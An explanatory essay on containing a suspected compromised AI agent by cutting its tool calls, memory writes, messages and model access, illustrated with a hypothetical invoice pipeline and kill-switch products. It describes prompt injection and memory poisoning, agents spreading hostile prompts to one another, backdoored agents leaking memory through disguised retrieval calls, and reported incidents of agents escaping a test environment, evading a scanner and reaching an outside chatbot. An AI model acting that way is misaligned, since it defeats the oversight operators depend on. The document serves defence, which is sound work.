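# Isolating a suspected compromised AI agent by revoking its tools, memory writes and messages

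## Host isolation in computer security and the parts of an AI agent it would have to cover

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model's output can call tools, store notes and send messages to other agents. Companies use agents to read mail, write code and handle payments. An agent can go wrong by following hostile instructions planted in the material it reads, or by straying from its task without any attacker. Either way, the operator may notice odd behaviour well before anyone can explain it, and has to act in the meantime. One response is isolation, in which the operator withdraws some or all of the agent's means of affecting anything outside itself but keeps the ability to restore them.

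Security teams already isolate computers they suspect are compromised. In host isolation (a "host" is a computer on a network), they cut the machine off from the network but leave it switched on and keep their own connection to it. Host isolation is one form of containment. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines containment as preventing the expansion of an incident and treats removing the attacker's foothold as a separate, later step. Containment can therefore begin before a full diagnosis, which is much of its appeal for agents.

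### What host isolation cuts and what it leaves open

Endpoint security products run a small program on every computer that reports to a central service. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* describes how an analyst using Defender for Endpoint isolates a suspect computer by opening its page, selecting the isolation option, typing a reason and confirming. The computer then loses all its network connections except the one to the Defender service, which continues to monitor it. This makes it much harder for an attacker to control the computer remotely, copy data off it or use it to reach neighbouring machines. The same console offers a remote shell for running commands on the computer, and a package of evidence that lists running processes, open connections, scheduled tasks and sign-ins. Elastic's *Isolate a host* describes a similar arrangement in a competing product, where isolated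 computers can still send data to the security system.

Switching the machine off would also stop the attacker, but it would erase the computer's working memory and the evidence of the attack held there. In *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises victims to unplug the network cable or take the device off Wi-Fi, and to power down only if they cannot disconnect it. CISA also warns that intruders may monitor a company's messages to learn whether they have been noticed, and may spread further before the network is taken offline if they find out. It therefore advises staff to coordinate the isolation of affected systems and to communicate by phone.

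Isolation can be full or selective. Under full isolation, Microsoft Defender blocks everything except its own essential traffic (Microsoft, *Isolation exclusions*). Under selective isolation, an administrator can write exceptions in advance. *Maintain connectivity for essential services with selective network isolation*, a post by the Microsoft employee amibarayev (2025), explains that Microsoft added the selective mode because management tools and other security software often have to keep working during a breach.

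The exceptions are easy to get wrong because any condition left blank counts as unrestricted. A rule can specify a program, a remote address and a direction of traffic, and traffic must meet every condition that the administrator fills in. If a rule specifies a program and the outbound direction but no address, that program can contact any address. Microsoft warns that every exclusion weakens the isolation.

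Defender has some further variants that turn out to matter for agents:

- A compromised computer may not run Defender at all. Every computer that does run it can then refuse traffic to and from the suspect, although the instruction can take up to five minutes to reach them.
- Defender can contain a user account instead of a machine. Protected computers then refuse that account's network log-ins and end its remote sessions, while the account itself stays valid in the company's identity system.
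- For machines that a company cannot do without, such as the servers that check log-ins, Defender blocks only particular ports and directions, so that the server goes on doing its job.

An analyst can lift the isolation at any time by pressing one button, but Microsoft lists ways this can fail. Some isolated machines stop responding, and for those an administrator can download a release script that works only on that device and expires after three days. A computer that sends all its traffic through a VPN also loses contact with the Defender service when isolated, although that connection was meant to stay open. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long a measure is meant to last when choosing one. Their examples are an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours, a temporary workaround lasting two weeks, and a permanent solution.

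### The parts of an agent

A company might pay its suppliers through four AI agents. A reader agent opens the suppliers' emails and extracts the invoices. A matcher checks each invoice against the company's records and writes the result to a memory that all four agents share. A payer prepares payments from those results, and a reporter summarizes the day's work for the finance staff.

Government guides largely agree on the parts of an AI agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre published jointly with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. *What is a Baseline?*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, lists the model, instructions, tools and memory. For isolation, it helps to add the harness (the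 software around the model) and the credentials the agent uses to access outside services.

Where an agent can be isolated depends on how its work is split between the model and the harness. The model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open an email or look up a purchase order itself. When the matcher needs a record, the model outputs the name of a tool and the details to look up. The harness runs that tool and adds the result to the agent's context, the running text that the model processes. Memory consists of notes that the harness stores outside the context and adds back when they seem relevant.

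Messages to other agents usually pass through the harness as well, increasingly in standard formats. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the two best known. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (November 2024) connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent Protocol (April 2025) connects agents to one another.

Outside systems check an agent's credentials. An accounting system, for example, checks a key or token and grants the access it allows, whether the agent using it is sound or compromised. A single AI system can hold many credentials. Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers through security incidents, told a NIST workshop to catalogue execution roles, API keys, service accounts, delegation tokens and the chains of trust between services before any incident. He also wanted a decision tree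 prepared in advance for what one can isolate without breaking production.

### How an agent comes to be compromised

The best-known way to compromise an agent is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The reader in the invoice pipeline is exposed to this kind of attack because its job is to open mail from outside.

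*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by the boundary that fails first. It uses "isolation" to mean the permanent separation of an agent's parts, a broader sense than an emergency cut-off. User input can override the agent's standing instructions. Tool output can carry commands, and so can a tool's description, which the model reads before calling any tool. The harness may carry out the model's proposed actions without checking them. The agent may treat another agent's message as trusted reasoning, and the wider environment also introduces its own content and state.

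Memory makes several of these problems worse because a poisoned note outlasts the conversation that produced it. The matcher never opens an email, but it depends on the reader's output and the shared memory, so an attacker can reach it through either.

An agent can also stray from its assigned task without being attacked. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, US agencies call a serious case of this an "SI control incident" (SI for super intelligence), and the term excludes prompt injection. An operator who first notices odd behavior usually cannot tell whether the agent was attacked, so "compromised" here covers both cases.

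*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes an early experiment on how fast a hostile prompt can spread between agents. The prompt also ordered each agent to pass it on. In a simulated small town, agents running on GPT-4o, then a leading model, met in random pairs, with four exchanges to a turn. One agent began infected. Every agent was infected by turn 4.7 in a town of ten and by turn 6.3 in a town of twenty. Turns don't translate directly into minutes, but software can complete several exchanges before a person finishes reading the first alert.

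In the simulated town, at least, the spread depended on memory as much as on conversation. Agents retrieved only their three top-ranked memories at a time, and the ranking depended partly on how important the model rated each one. The infectious prompt manipulated its own rating to stay near the top. When the researchers removed that manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero. Blocking messages alone would have left the memory part of the mechanism in place.

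Lee and Tiwari also tested agents in a fixed chain, which is closer to the invoice pipeline. When each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, the attack failed if a single agent didn't pass the prompt on, and the success rate was about 20% lower than when every agent saw the whole history. With the whole history, later agents could still pick up the prompt after one failed to pass it on. The simulations used models that are now old, so the numbers are out of date. It is probably still true that taking one agent out of a chain protects the rest only if they have no other way of reading what it wrote.

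### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

One morning, before the payer prepares its payments at noon, the matcher writes a new bank account number for a long-standing supplier into the shared memory. Nothing in the company's records explains the change. The supplier may have changed banks, a fraudster may have hidden a sentence in an email that the reader passed along, or the matcher may have used a note that someone poisoned weeks ago.

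If the matcher were a laptop, the security team would isolate it and then investigate. Most parts of that routine have a counterpart in an AI agent.

| Host isolation | Counterpart for an agent |
| --- | --- |
| The computer | The harness with the agent's context and memory; the model often runs elsewhere |
| Its network connection | Tool calls, memory writes and outgoing messages |
| The link to the security service | The operator's access to the harness, its logs and the agent's context |
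| Power on, to save volatile memory | A live session, to save the context and any unfinished plan |
| Full isolation | Refusal of every tool call, memory write and outgoing message |
| Selective isolation with exceptions | Permission for a few named calls, such as read-only lookups |
| Containment of a user account | Withdrawal of the agent's credentials |
| Refusal of traffic by neighbouring computers | Refusal by other agents' harnesses to accept the suspect's messages |
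| Release | Return of access, after a check of context and memory |

The second row obscures the largest difference between a computer and an agent. A program on a computer can close the machine's network connection, but an agent has no single connection to close. Tool calls, memory writes and messages normally pass through the harness, but if a tool runs code, that code may be able to open connections that bypass it. A token that has leaked from the harness also keeps working wherever someone uses it, until the service that issued it stops accepting it.

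Isolating an agent at the model works poorly because one model commonly serves many agents. All four agents in the pipeline may send their text to the same model at an outside company, so shutting it off would also stop three agents that nobody suspects. Replacing the model might not help either, because the hostile instruction sits in the matcher's context or in the shared memory, where the new model would read it too. Host isolation can cause a milder version of this problem. Microsoft notes that isolating a server running its Hyper-V software cuts off the network for every virtual machine on that server.

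Agents may share an identity as well. If all four log in to the accounting system under one service account, the operator cannot revoke the matcher's access without also revoking the payer's and the reporter's. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security firm recommends giving every agent its own narrow, short-lived credential that the owner can revoke. He has a commercial interest in this area, but separate credentials would let the operator cut off the matcher alone.

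Even if the agents had separate credentials, cutting off the matcher would leave the new account number in shared memory, where the payer could still read it. An isolated laptop may also have left bad files on a shared drive, so the difference is partly one of degree, but it is large when other agents act on what they find in memory. Jing and colleagues judge that shared memory and the links between agents make it much harder to roll a system back.

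The connection that stays open during isolation is also less trustworthy for an agent than for a laptop. On a laptop, a separate security program collects the evidence. If investigators asked an agent what happened, its answer would come from the same context that holds the hostile text. Logs from the harness and from outside services are closer to Defender's evidence package than the agent's answer is.

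People disagree about what the operator should do about the matcher before noon. Some would isolate it, often only partially, by blocking its tools, memory writes or outbound messages while it keeps running. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) presents containment partly as a guard against "excessive system-wide suspension". Others would stop the matcher outright, by ending its process or refusing it any further model output, because an operator can overlook a channel when isolating it. Still others would correct the matcher while it works, by changing what it reads, plans or says, so that invoice processing continues. The choice depends on how quickly and completely the operator can withdraw access, and on how sure anyone must be before acting, since the supplier may simply have changed banks. It also depends on whether the payer and the reporter can carry on without the matcher, and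 on who or what should give the order.

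## Keeping the agent running while its tools, memory writes and messages are cut

Supporters of partial isolation, which leaves the matcher running, say it limits the harm, preserves evidence and is easy to undo. The operator also doesn't have to suspend a whole system because of one suspect agent.

### Why cut channels and not the whole system

Security teams are used to containing a device, server, network or account. The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) argues that these units fit AI systems badly, because an AI system's behaviour comes from a model, its data and outside services working together. An operator who can't tell which of them is at fault tends to shut down everything. The institute prefers to contain the fault "at the smallest possible unit", while "keeping as many unaffected components operational as possible". For agents,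 it treats calls to outside services, individual modules and writes to user memory as separate units, so an operator can cut one and leave the others working.

The institute illustrates this with a hypothetical warehouse. A planning agent reads an outside report containing a hidden instruction and orders an unauthorized shipment. In the bad version, staff notice only after the goods have left, the company's AI suppliers can't explain what happened, and management goes back to manual systems. In the good version, monitoring software finds the abnormal command, a policy engine blocks the shipping order, and the rest of the work continues. The good version assumes that the software can identify the bad instruction quickly. Our operator has an unexplained bank account number and no diagnosis, so that assumption doesn't hold.

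The evidence argument is clearest in *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project under the standards body OASIS. Its containment measures for agents are to disable tools, tighten authorization and check that the agent has no more privileges than it needs. It asks responders to take forensic copies first, to contain the incident "without destroying evidence", and to consider how containment will affect the business. It also notes that a model generally won't produce the same output twice from the same input. Investigators therefore need the matcher's original outputs, because they can't count on rerunning it to see what it did.

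The coalition doesn't recommend partial isolation for every case. In its sample playbook for prompt injection, the response depends on how the hostile text got in. If it came from a user, responders suspend that user's session. If it came from a retrieved web page, they filter or remove the page. If someone put it in the agent's own configuration, they take the agent offline. This is sensible once responders know the route, but they may not know it at the start of an incident.

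*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) offers probably the best argument for acting without that knowledge. The paper studies attacks in which a dormant instruction spreads among agents and activates later. It lists measures that can break such a chain, including revoking credentials, cutting outbound network access, and turning off automatic forwarding and synchronization. According to Matsuoka, these measures can work "even when the trigger or semantic policy is not fully understood". For example, blocking a payment stops it regardless of why the agent attempted it.

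These measures are also fairly easy to reverse. If the supplier really did change banks, the operator can lift the blocks and release the matcher's held work. None of these sources reports a trial in which operators isolated live agents this way and measured the results, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on experiments with individual controls.

### Tools and credentials

Suppose the alert about the account number reaches the operator at ten, two hours before the payer prepares its payments. The operator first saves a copy of the matcher's context and memory. This should be quick because both are mostly text. If copying is slow, the operator should block the tools first, since refusing a tool call doesn't erase anything.

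The operator then sets a rule at the tool gateway, a checkpoint outside the model through which the agent's tool calls pass. The gateway blocks every call the matcher requests from that point on. The model only proposes calls, so the block works without the model's cooperation. The rule can't reverse finished calls, and calls that an outside service is still processing may complete.

When the gateway refuses a call, the harness still has to return a result to the model. If that result mentions a security investigation, it may trigger a hostile instruction about what to do if the compromise is discovered. A plain error message reveals less. Each refusal also adds text to the context, which is another reason to save a copy of the context early.

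Next, the operator revokes the matcher's credentials at the services that issued them, because the gateway covers only calls that pass through it and a credential may work from anywhere. The Coalition for Secure AI recounts the 2019 breach at the US bank Capital One, in which an attacker obtained temporary credentials from the bank's cloud systems, used them to reach more than 700 storage areas, and copied about 30 gigabytes to a personal computer. Blocking the compromised server's own requests would have done little against someone who already had its credentials. In the coalition's playbook for this kind of breach, responders both isolate the machine and revoke its keys.

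Revocation alone isn't enough either. Some services keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, and some internal tools don't require a credential. Revocation is also harder to undo, since the operator may have to issue and install new credentials, whereas deleting a gateway rule restores access at once. When the suspicion is weak, it may be reasonable to block everything at the gateway and revoke only the credentials that could be used to do serious damage outside it.

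Read-only tools can sometimes stay on, and they are useful to an operator who wants to see whether the matcher's work still makes sense. But a tool that changes nothing can still leak data. To fetch a web page, the agent sends an address to an outside server, and it can put an invoice number or a password in that address. Matsuoka cites an experiment in which agents with a planted backdoor read their memory and sent out its contents through calls disguised as retrieval. A read-only tool seems safe to leave on if it meets these conditions:

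- Its requests go only to systems that the company controls, and no outsider can read the logs of those requests.
- Its results don't include fresh text from outsiders, such as new emails or web pages.
- It can't expose records much more sensitive than those the matcher has already seen.
- It needs no credential that would also let the matcher make changes.

By this test, the matcher could keep looking up purchase orders in the company's database. It would lose web search and any tool that runs code, because code can open its own connections.

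### Memory writes

Memory is harder to close than tools because the harness may write to it without a tool call. A rule that blocks only the tool named "save to memory" would miss several routes:

- Private memory holds notes that only the matcher reads. A hostile note there can bring the problem back after the operator restores access.
- Shared memory is where the payer and the reporter get the matcher's results, so it is the most urgent to close.
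- Files include documents the matcher produces, but also startup instructions, settings and add-on skills that the harness loads at the start of each session.
- Automatic summaries are condensed versions of the context, which many harnesses make when it becomes too long, and some harnesses save them for later sessions.

The configuration files usually get too little attention. Matsuoka reports a survey of 393 publicly shared templates for agent personalities, none of which protected the agent's core configuration against changes requested by another agent. If the matcher runs from a similar template, an attacker may be able to change its configuration without using its memory.

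Automatic summaries are hard to control because they are saved without the model or anyone else deciding to save them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that the more subtle poisoned entries look like ordinary facts, policies or past experiences and contain no command to save anything. Filters built to catch prompt injection miss them. The study therefore recommends controls at the point where text enters memory, including a filter on summaries that separates trusted from untrusted content. During an incident, an operator can use a cruder control and stop the harness from saving any summary of the matcher's session.

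A model can process only so much text at once, so a long session may halt if the harness isn't allowed to condense it. One compromise is to let the harness summarize within the live session but not keep the summary afterwards. Investigators should have the full text before the harness summarizes it, since a summary may omit the sentence they are looking for.

It is also better for the harness to divert blocked writes to a separate store that only the investigators can read than to discard them. If the matcher tries to write the same account number four more times, the investigators can use those attempts to help judge whether it is compromised. If the alarm turns out to be false, the operator can check the diverted entries and add them to the shared memory.

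### Messages in and out

Cutting an agent's tools but leaving its messages open could be a serious mistake. Matsuoka notes that an agent whose destructive action fails can still pass the hostile instruction to other agents, some of which may have more authority. For example, the matcher can't make payments, but it can message an agent that can.

Matsuoka also gives a small calculation that shows why weak links between agents matter. It has two classes of agent, and neither can sustain an infection on its own, because each infected agent infects fewer than one other of its class on average. When the two classes can also infect each other, the combined reproduction number (the spectral radius of the matrix of infection rates) rises to 1.092. Because this is above 1, early spread sustains itself on average. Outside isolation and controls on persistent memory lower the number to 0.381. The inputs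 are invented, so the result doesn't measure how fast real agents infect one another, but it shows that an operator can't judge the danger by looking at each class of agent separately.

The operator could make the harness drop the matcher's outgoing messages, but holding them for review is usually better. Dropping them loses work if the matcher turns out to be sound, and evidence if it doesn't, while held messages can be sent once someone has checked them. The AI Safety Institute notes that draft guidance from NIST lists suspending the autonomy of a compromised AI system among its response measures. Holding messages does roughly that, since the matcher can still write them but a person decides whether to send them.

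An operator with dozens of agents and thousands of messages to review may want to give the job to another model, but that model would be reading text that may contain a working attack. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that AI tools used in an investigation can become targets, and it suggests running them in isolated environments. A reviewing model should probably have no tools, no memory and no way to release a message by itself.

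Whether to cut incoming messages is harder to decide. If the matcher still receives invoices from the reader, it can keep preparing results for later release, and investigators can see how it handles new cases. But the hostile instruction may have come from the reader, and another message might contain the phrase that activates a dormant instruction. If the inbox is closed completely, the other agents may keep retrying or treat the silence as an error.

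A reasonable default is for the harness to accept and store incoming messages without showing them to the matcher. Senders then carry on as before, and the operator can look through the queue and pass on a few invoices from well-known suppliers. This only works for a while, because by noon the queue could hold a morning's worth of invoices that someone will have to process.

### What has to stay open

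The harness should keep logging everything the matcher does, including what the gateway refuses. The Coalition for Secure AI asks for the standing instructions, prompts, raw model outputs, tool calls with their arguments, and documents the agent retrieved. It also asks for logs from the outside systems involved. Those logs are especially useful here because the matcher can't edit them.

The operator's connection to the matcher also needs protection. The AI Safety Institute recommends a separate control interface with higher privileges, which keeps working when the AI system misbehaves. In practice, the matcher should have no credential or tool that can change gateway rules, delete logs or lift its own isolation. If the operator can control the matcher only through chat messages, the matcher will read the instruction to stand down in the same context as the attacker's instructions and may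 follow those instead.

The copy from the start of the incident will soon be out of date, so the harness should save the context again at intervals. Each copy should record the model's version and settings, the memory entries the harness has added, and any plan the matcher has begun. The coalition's list of containment measures also includes resetting an agent's memory and clearing its conversation history, but those steps can wait until investigators have checked that their copies are complete.

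### What read-only memory leaves in place

Blocking the matcher's writes doesn't remove what is already in memory, whether an old poisoned note or the new account number. The money could therefore still go to a fraudster at noon, even if the operator has followed every step so far.

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested a safety reminder placed before and after the user's request. The reminder told the agent not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation, and later to ask before acting on a stored rule in a way that might disclose information. Far fewer attacks got into memory through images and PDFs, though the improvement for plain text was smaller. Once a malicious instruction was in memory, the reminder made almost no difference to whether it worked in a later session. Blocking memory writes in the harness should stop new entries more reliably than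 a reminder, which the model can ignore, but it would not stop instructions already stored from working.

Blocking reads deals with the old entries more directly. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested defences against an attack that planted a rule in one session and relied on it in a later one. The rule got into memory in all 2,520 attack runs, so the defences differed only in what happened afterwards. In the 2,160 runs where the agent still had its memory recall tool, it retrieved the attacker's rule every time. One defence had a second model judge what the agent retrieved, and the attack still succeeded in 88.9% of runs. With the recall tool removed, the attack succeeded in 11.1%.

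The remaining 11.1% may come from a single model that got around the missing tool every time, rather than from every model having a one-in-nine chance of doing so. Nine models had 40 runs each, so one model's runs make up 11.1% of the total. In a narrower comparison of seven models, the attack never succeeded without the recall tool. The possibility that one model accounts for all the successes is a good reason to test the block on whatever model the matcher uses.

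Blocking memory reads doesn't remove what the matcher has already read. If it read the poisoned note at nine, the note is still in its context at ten, and the matcher might go on following it for the rest of the session. A read block helps most when the harness starts a fresh session, or when the attack depends on a memory that the matcher hasn't yet retrieved.

Removing recall can also make the agent useless. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) compared several memory controls on three attacks and four harmless tasks. Removing recall blocked all three attacks but also broke all four tasks. Every task depended on something in memory, so this is close to a worst case. An agent that gets everything it needs from the current invoice would lose much less.

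In rough terms, blocking only a suspected agent's memory writes protects other agents from new entries, but the suspect can keep following old ones. Blocking only its reads keeps more of the old poisoned entries out of its context, but it can still write new ones that other agents will read. Blocking both closes the two routes, but the agent loses access to everything outside its present session. *MemPoison* (2026) supports combining controls. It found that checks on new entries mainly caught the most visible poisoning and were less effective against entries that become harmful only in combination or when a trigger appears. No single family of defences covered every stage.

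*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts memory defences by whether they act before the agent stores something, when it retrieves something, or just before a memory affects a decision. Refusing calls at the tool gateway is a defence of the last kind. The matcher may still read a bad note and treat it as true, but it can't change any records as a result. Blocking memory reads is therefore less urgent for the matcher itself if its tools and messages are already cut off.

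The payer has not been isolated and its tools still work, so the operator also has to make the matcher's recent entries unavailable to the other agents. In the Coalition for Secure AI's playbook for poisoned memory, responders suspend access to the affected part of the memory before they analyse or delete anything. In the invoice pipeline, the operator could hide every entry the matcher has written since the last payment run that someone checked, though this may hide a lot of good work. If the old entry for the supplier's account is still there, the operator must also decide whether the payer may use it.

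Hiding the right entries requires a record of who wrote each one and what it was based on. Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, stores each entry with its writer's cryptographic signature and a list of the earlier entries that went into it. A new entry gets the lowest trust label among the earlier entries that influenced it strongly enough. If the matcher summarizes a stranger's email, the summary therefore stays untrusted even though the matcher wrote it. Other agents can read the summary, but a gate blocks sensitive actions that rely on it, such as a payment to an account number that came only from that email.

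In the comparison described above, this approach blocked all three attacks and kept all four harmless tasks working. Ouyang and Hou ran those tests with scripted attacks and no live model, and their version of "removing recall" was a stand-in for rival systems. They also found ways to bypass the defense. If the agent writes an entry without declaring what it was based on, and the harness hasn't detected a recent retrieval, the default settings treat the entry as trusted. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on entries with no known origin, but it also blocked one of the four harmless tasks. The company would have needed to be recording the origin of entries before the incident, because an operator can't add those records once one has begun.

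### Levels of isolation

The controls combine into levels, each adding to the one before. This is only one way to name and order the levels, and a different pipeline might need another.

| Level | What the operator blocks | What the matcher can still do | What the pipeline loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Refuse risky actions | Tools that change records, run code or contact outsiders, and the credentials for them | Look up internal records, use memory, message other agents | Little, but a hostile instruction can still spread |
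| 2. Make memory read-only | Also writes to private and shared memory, files and saved summaries | Read records and memory, message other agents | New results in shared memory |
| 3. Hold messages | Also outgoing messages, until someone reviews them | Read, and draft results for later release | All new results from the matcher until review |
| 4. Close memory and inbox | Also memory reads and incoming messages | Work on what is already in its context, look up internal records | Work on new invoices, and drafts that need past notes |
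| 5. Isolate fully | Also every remaining tool and credential | Produce text that goes only to the log | Everything the matcher did, and the work of any agent that shares its credentials |

Level 1 disrupts little and may be right for an agent that works alone and has made one odd request. It is probably too weak for an agent in a pipeline, since the danger to the company comes mostly from the matcher giving the payer false information. Level 2 has a similar weakness, because a matcher that can no longer write the account number to memory could still send it in a message.

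Level 3 looks like the right place to start for the matcher, together with hiding its recent entries from the other agents. The operator can move down to level 2 if the first few held messages look normal, or up to level 5 if the matcher starts trying tools it has never used. Starting high and loosening is generally safer than the reverse, because the operator can release a held message an hour late but can't recall one that the payer has already acted on.

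The higher levels have drawbacks. At level 5 the matcher can do so little that investigators may learn almost nothing from watching it, and the company still pays to run the model. An operator at that level should ask whether there is any reason to keep the matcher running.

### Whether a suspect should run at all

A simple objection to keeping the matcher running is that it can't do anything wrong if it's stopped, whereas every level in the table depends on someone having found all the channels and closed them properly.

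The usual argument for keeping a suspected system running is that it preserves evidence. This is a good argument for laptops but a weaker one for agents, because the harness can save the agent's context as text before ending the process. Investigators will still have what the model was reading. Ending the process destroys evidence mainly when the harness can't save everything, for example when a tool has left a program running whose state exists only in the computer's memory.

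Keeping the agent running adds evidence about what it would do next. Matsuoka writes that, with proper limits on an agent's authority, a destructive instruction turns into "failed proposals and forensic evidence". If the matcher tries to email the company's supplier list to an unfamiliar address, investigators learn the address from the refused call. They could also load the saved context into a test environment with fake tools. Because outputs vary, one replay might not show what the live matcher would have done, but twenty replays might show more than watching the live matcher once.

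I would therefore put more weight on reversibility and the work that continues. Most of the matcher's invoices have nothing to do with the suspicious supplier, so it can draft results for them while someone phones the supplier. If the supplier confirms the new account, a reviewer can release the morning's results before noon. If the operator had stopped the matcher, that work would only be starting then. How much this helps depends on how often such alarms are false and how many other agents are waiting.

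The reply fails if the operator can't be confident that the channels are closed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working inside a closed test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Matsuoka's account, traffic went through paste sites, file drops, public request-capture services and an open proxy, and the agent switched to another channel when one failed. Those agents were strong at hacking and had reduced safeguards, so their behavior is a poor guide to what an ordinary invoice-matching agent would do. But I don't think a partial cut is enough for an agent that can run code or has already shown it will look for a way around a block.

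This approach also fails if the agent can reach the controls. A matcher that can edit the harness's settings could lift its own isolation, and one that can edit the logs could spoil the evidence that was meant to justify the risk of keeping it running. The approach also fails for agents that do harm through the people who read their text. Holding all of a customer-service agent's messages for review stops its work anyway, and a tired reviewer might approve a persuasive reply that should have been blocked.

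Finally, keeping the agent running is worthwhile only if someone is watching it. If the alert arrives on a Friday night and nobody will read the log or the held messages until Monday, the matcher will produce no usable work over the weekend. Saving its context and ending the process would lose very little.

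## Stopping the agent outright

Partial isolation depends on a complete list of the agent's channels, which goes out of date whenever a developer adds a tool. Stopping the agent outright requires a much shorter list. The agent can choose a new action only when its model produces output, so the operator needs to find only the sources of that output, and most agents have one or two.

Partial isolation also leaves the agent further turns, which a capable model may use to look for a way around the block. Stopping the agent outright prevents this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that got around a scanner through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable on its own. The model explained this openly to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that a model that works well over long periods can learn the blind spots of an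 approval system. It paused internal use of the model and added new monitoring before restoring limited access.

Stopping the agent is also easier under pressure. Someone on duty at three in the morning may not know what many of the matcher's tools do, and shouldn't have to choose between five levels of isolation.

A stop doesn't undo what the matcher has already done, so the operator still has to hide its recent entries from the other agents.

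### Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system for stopping agents and other jobs in its own research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers every research job that uses a model, including the training and evaluation of agents. It halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

The system has three parts: the researcher's program, the inference engine (the software that runs a model on its processors) and the central Control Room service. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) gives the sequence:

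1. The researcher's program registers as a job and receives an identifier. OpenAI requires an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough to run, for any job that involves agents.
2. The program attaches the identifier to every request for model output.
3. Before answering, the engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped and denies the job's next authorization.
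5. The engine refuses the request, and the program gets no output.

The identifier lets Control Room block a suspect agent on every engine while other jobs, even those that share its model, carry on normally. One OpenAI engine can serve several jobs, and one job can use several models on different engines, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, so switching off one engine might leave the suspect running elsewhere. The invoice company could copy this design if each of its four agents had its own identifier and the matcher could not use the reporter's identifier or register under a new one.

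The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from caching. To handle the volume of requests, the system stores authorizations for a short time, so an engine can presumably keep using a stored approval after the stop order arrives. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI's definition of the figure as the maximum time between Control Room receiving the instruction and the job being unable to progress further. OpenAI wants to reduce it to zero. Until then, an agent that takes five seconds per step could take seven more steps after the order.

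If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers, which engineers call failing closed. An attacker who disables the service would stop the agents rather than free them, but a simple fault could also halt much legitimate research. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI had applied this rule to all research jobs on its frontier models and planned to extend it to the rest within days.

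*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the stop in the engines that run its models because research programs are a poor place for a critical safeguard. Many different people write those programs and change them often, while the engine software has far fewer versions and OpenAI manages it centrally. A research program must also get its output from an engine, so the stop works even if the program's own stop function has a bug. Diario TI adds that OpenAI continually searches for engines that someone has started without the Control Room check, whether by accident or on purpose.

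After a stop, the research program keeps running, and the engine refuses any further requests for output. This helps investigators because the program still holds its data. But anything the agent has already started may also continue. If the matcher had started a script to update 200 supplier records, refusing its next output wouldn't stop the script.

Such a script might also use another model. Diario TI reports that in September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited weak network filtering to put questions to an outside chatbot. Control Room can't block output from a model that another company runs, so this kind of stop still needs network controls.

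The September case also suggests that stopping an agent can be difficult. The run continued for two and a half hours after the alert because the automatic stop didn't work as expected and there was confusion about whether to end it. Control Room's 35 seconds begin only when it receives the order. That figure comes from OpenAI, and Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* notes that no independent body has published a check of the system. Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI has separate ways of taking down the models its customers use.

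### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

A company that rents its models can't add a check to the engines, but it can put one between its agents and the models. The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) launched a product of this kind, the AI Kill Switch, in the same month. It is part of Falcon Guardian, CrowdStrike's software for monitoring a company's AI agents.

In its announcement, CrowdStrike claims that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, but specifies that the stop works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning the computer running the agent. This gateway checks requests to models, not tool calls. At launch, the product could therefore cut an agent off from its model but couldn't yet end the agent's process on the computer.

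EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) lists controls still in development for endpoints, cloud environments, identities, apps and browsers. CrowdStrike claims that a stopped agent loses its access to the company network, but it is hard to know how completely the agent can be cut off while those controls are unfinished.

Stopping an agent achieves little if it soon starts again, and many companies use software that automatically restarts programs that end. CrowdStrike addresses this with a policy that prevents the agent from relaunching on a chosen computer or group of computers. A copy outside that group could presumably still start, so the operator needs to know everywhere the agent might run. Stopping the agent outright therefore still requires some of the list-making it was supposed to avoid.

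In *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026), Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, compared the product to a circuit breaker. The software can detect what an agent is doing, but a person must decide to cut it off and, later, to restore its access. Bernard called killing a process at the root "very binary", since the operator either kills the agent or doesn't. His description fits the planned endpoint control better than the one on sale, which blocks the agent's access to models through connected gateways but leaves its code in place.

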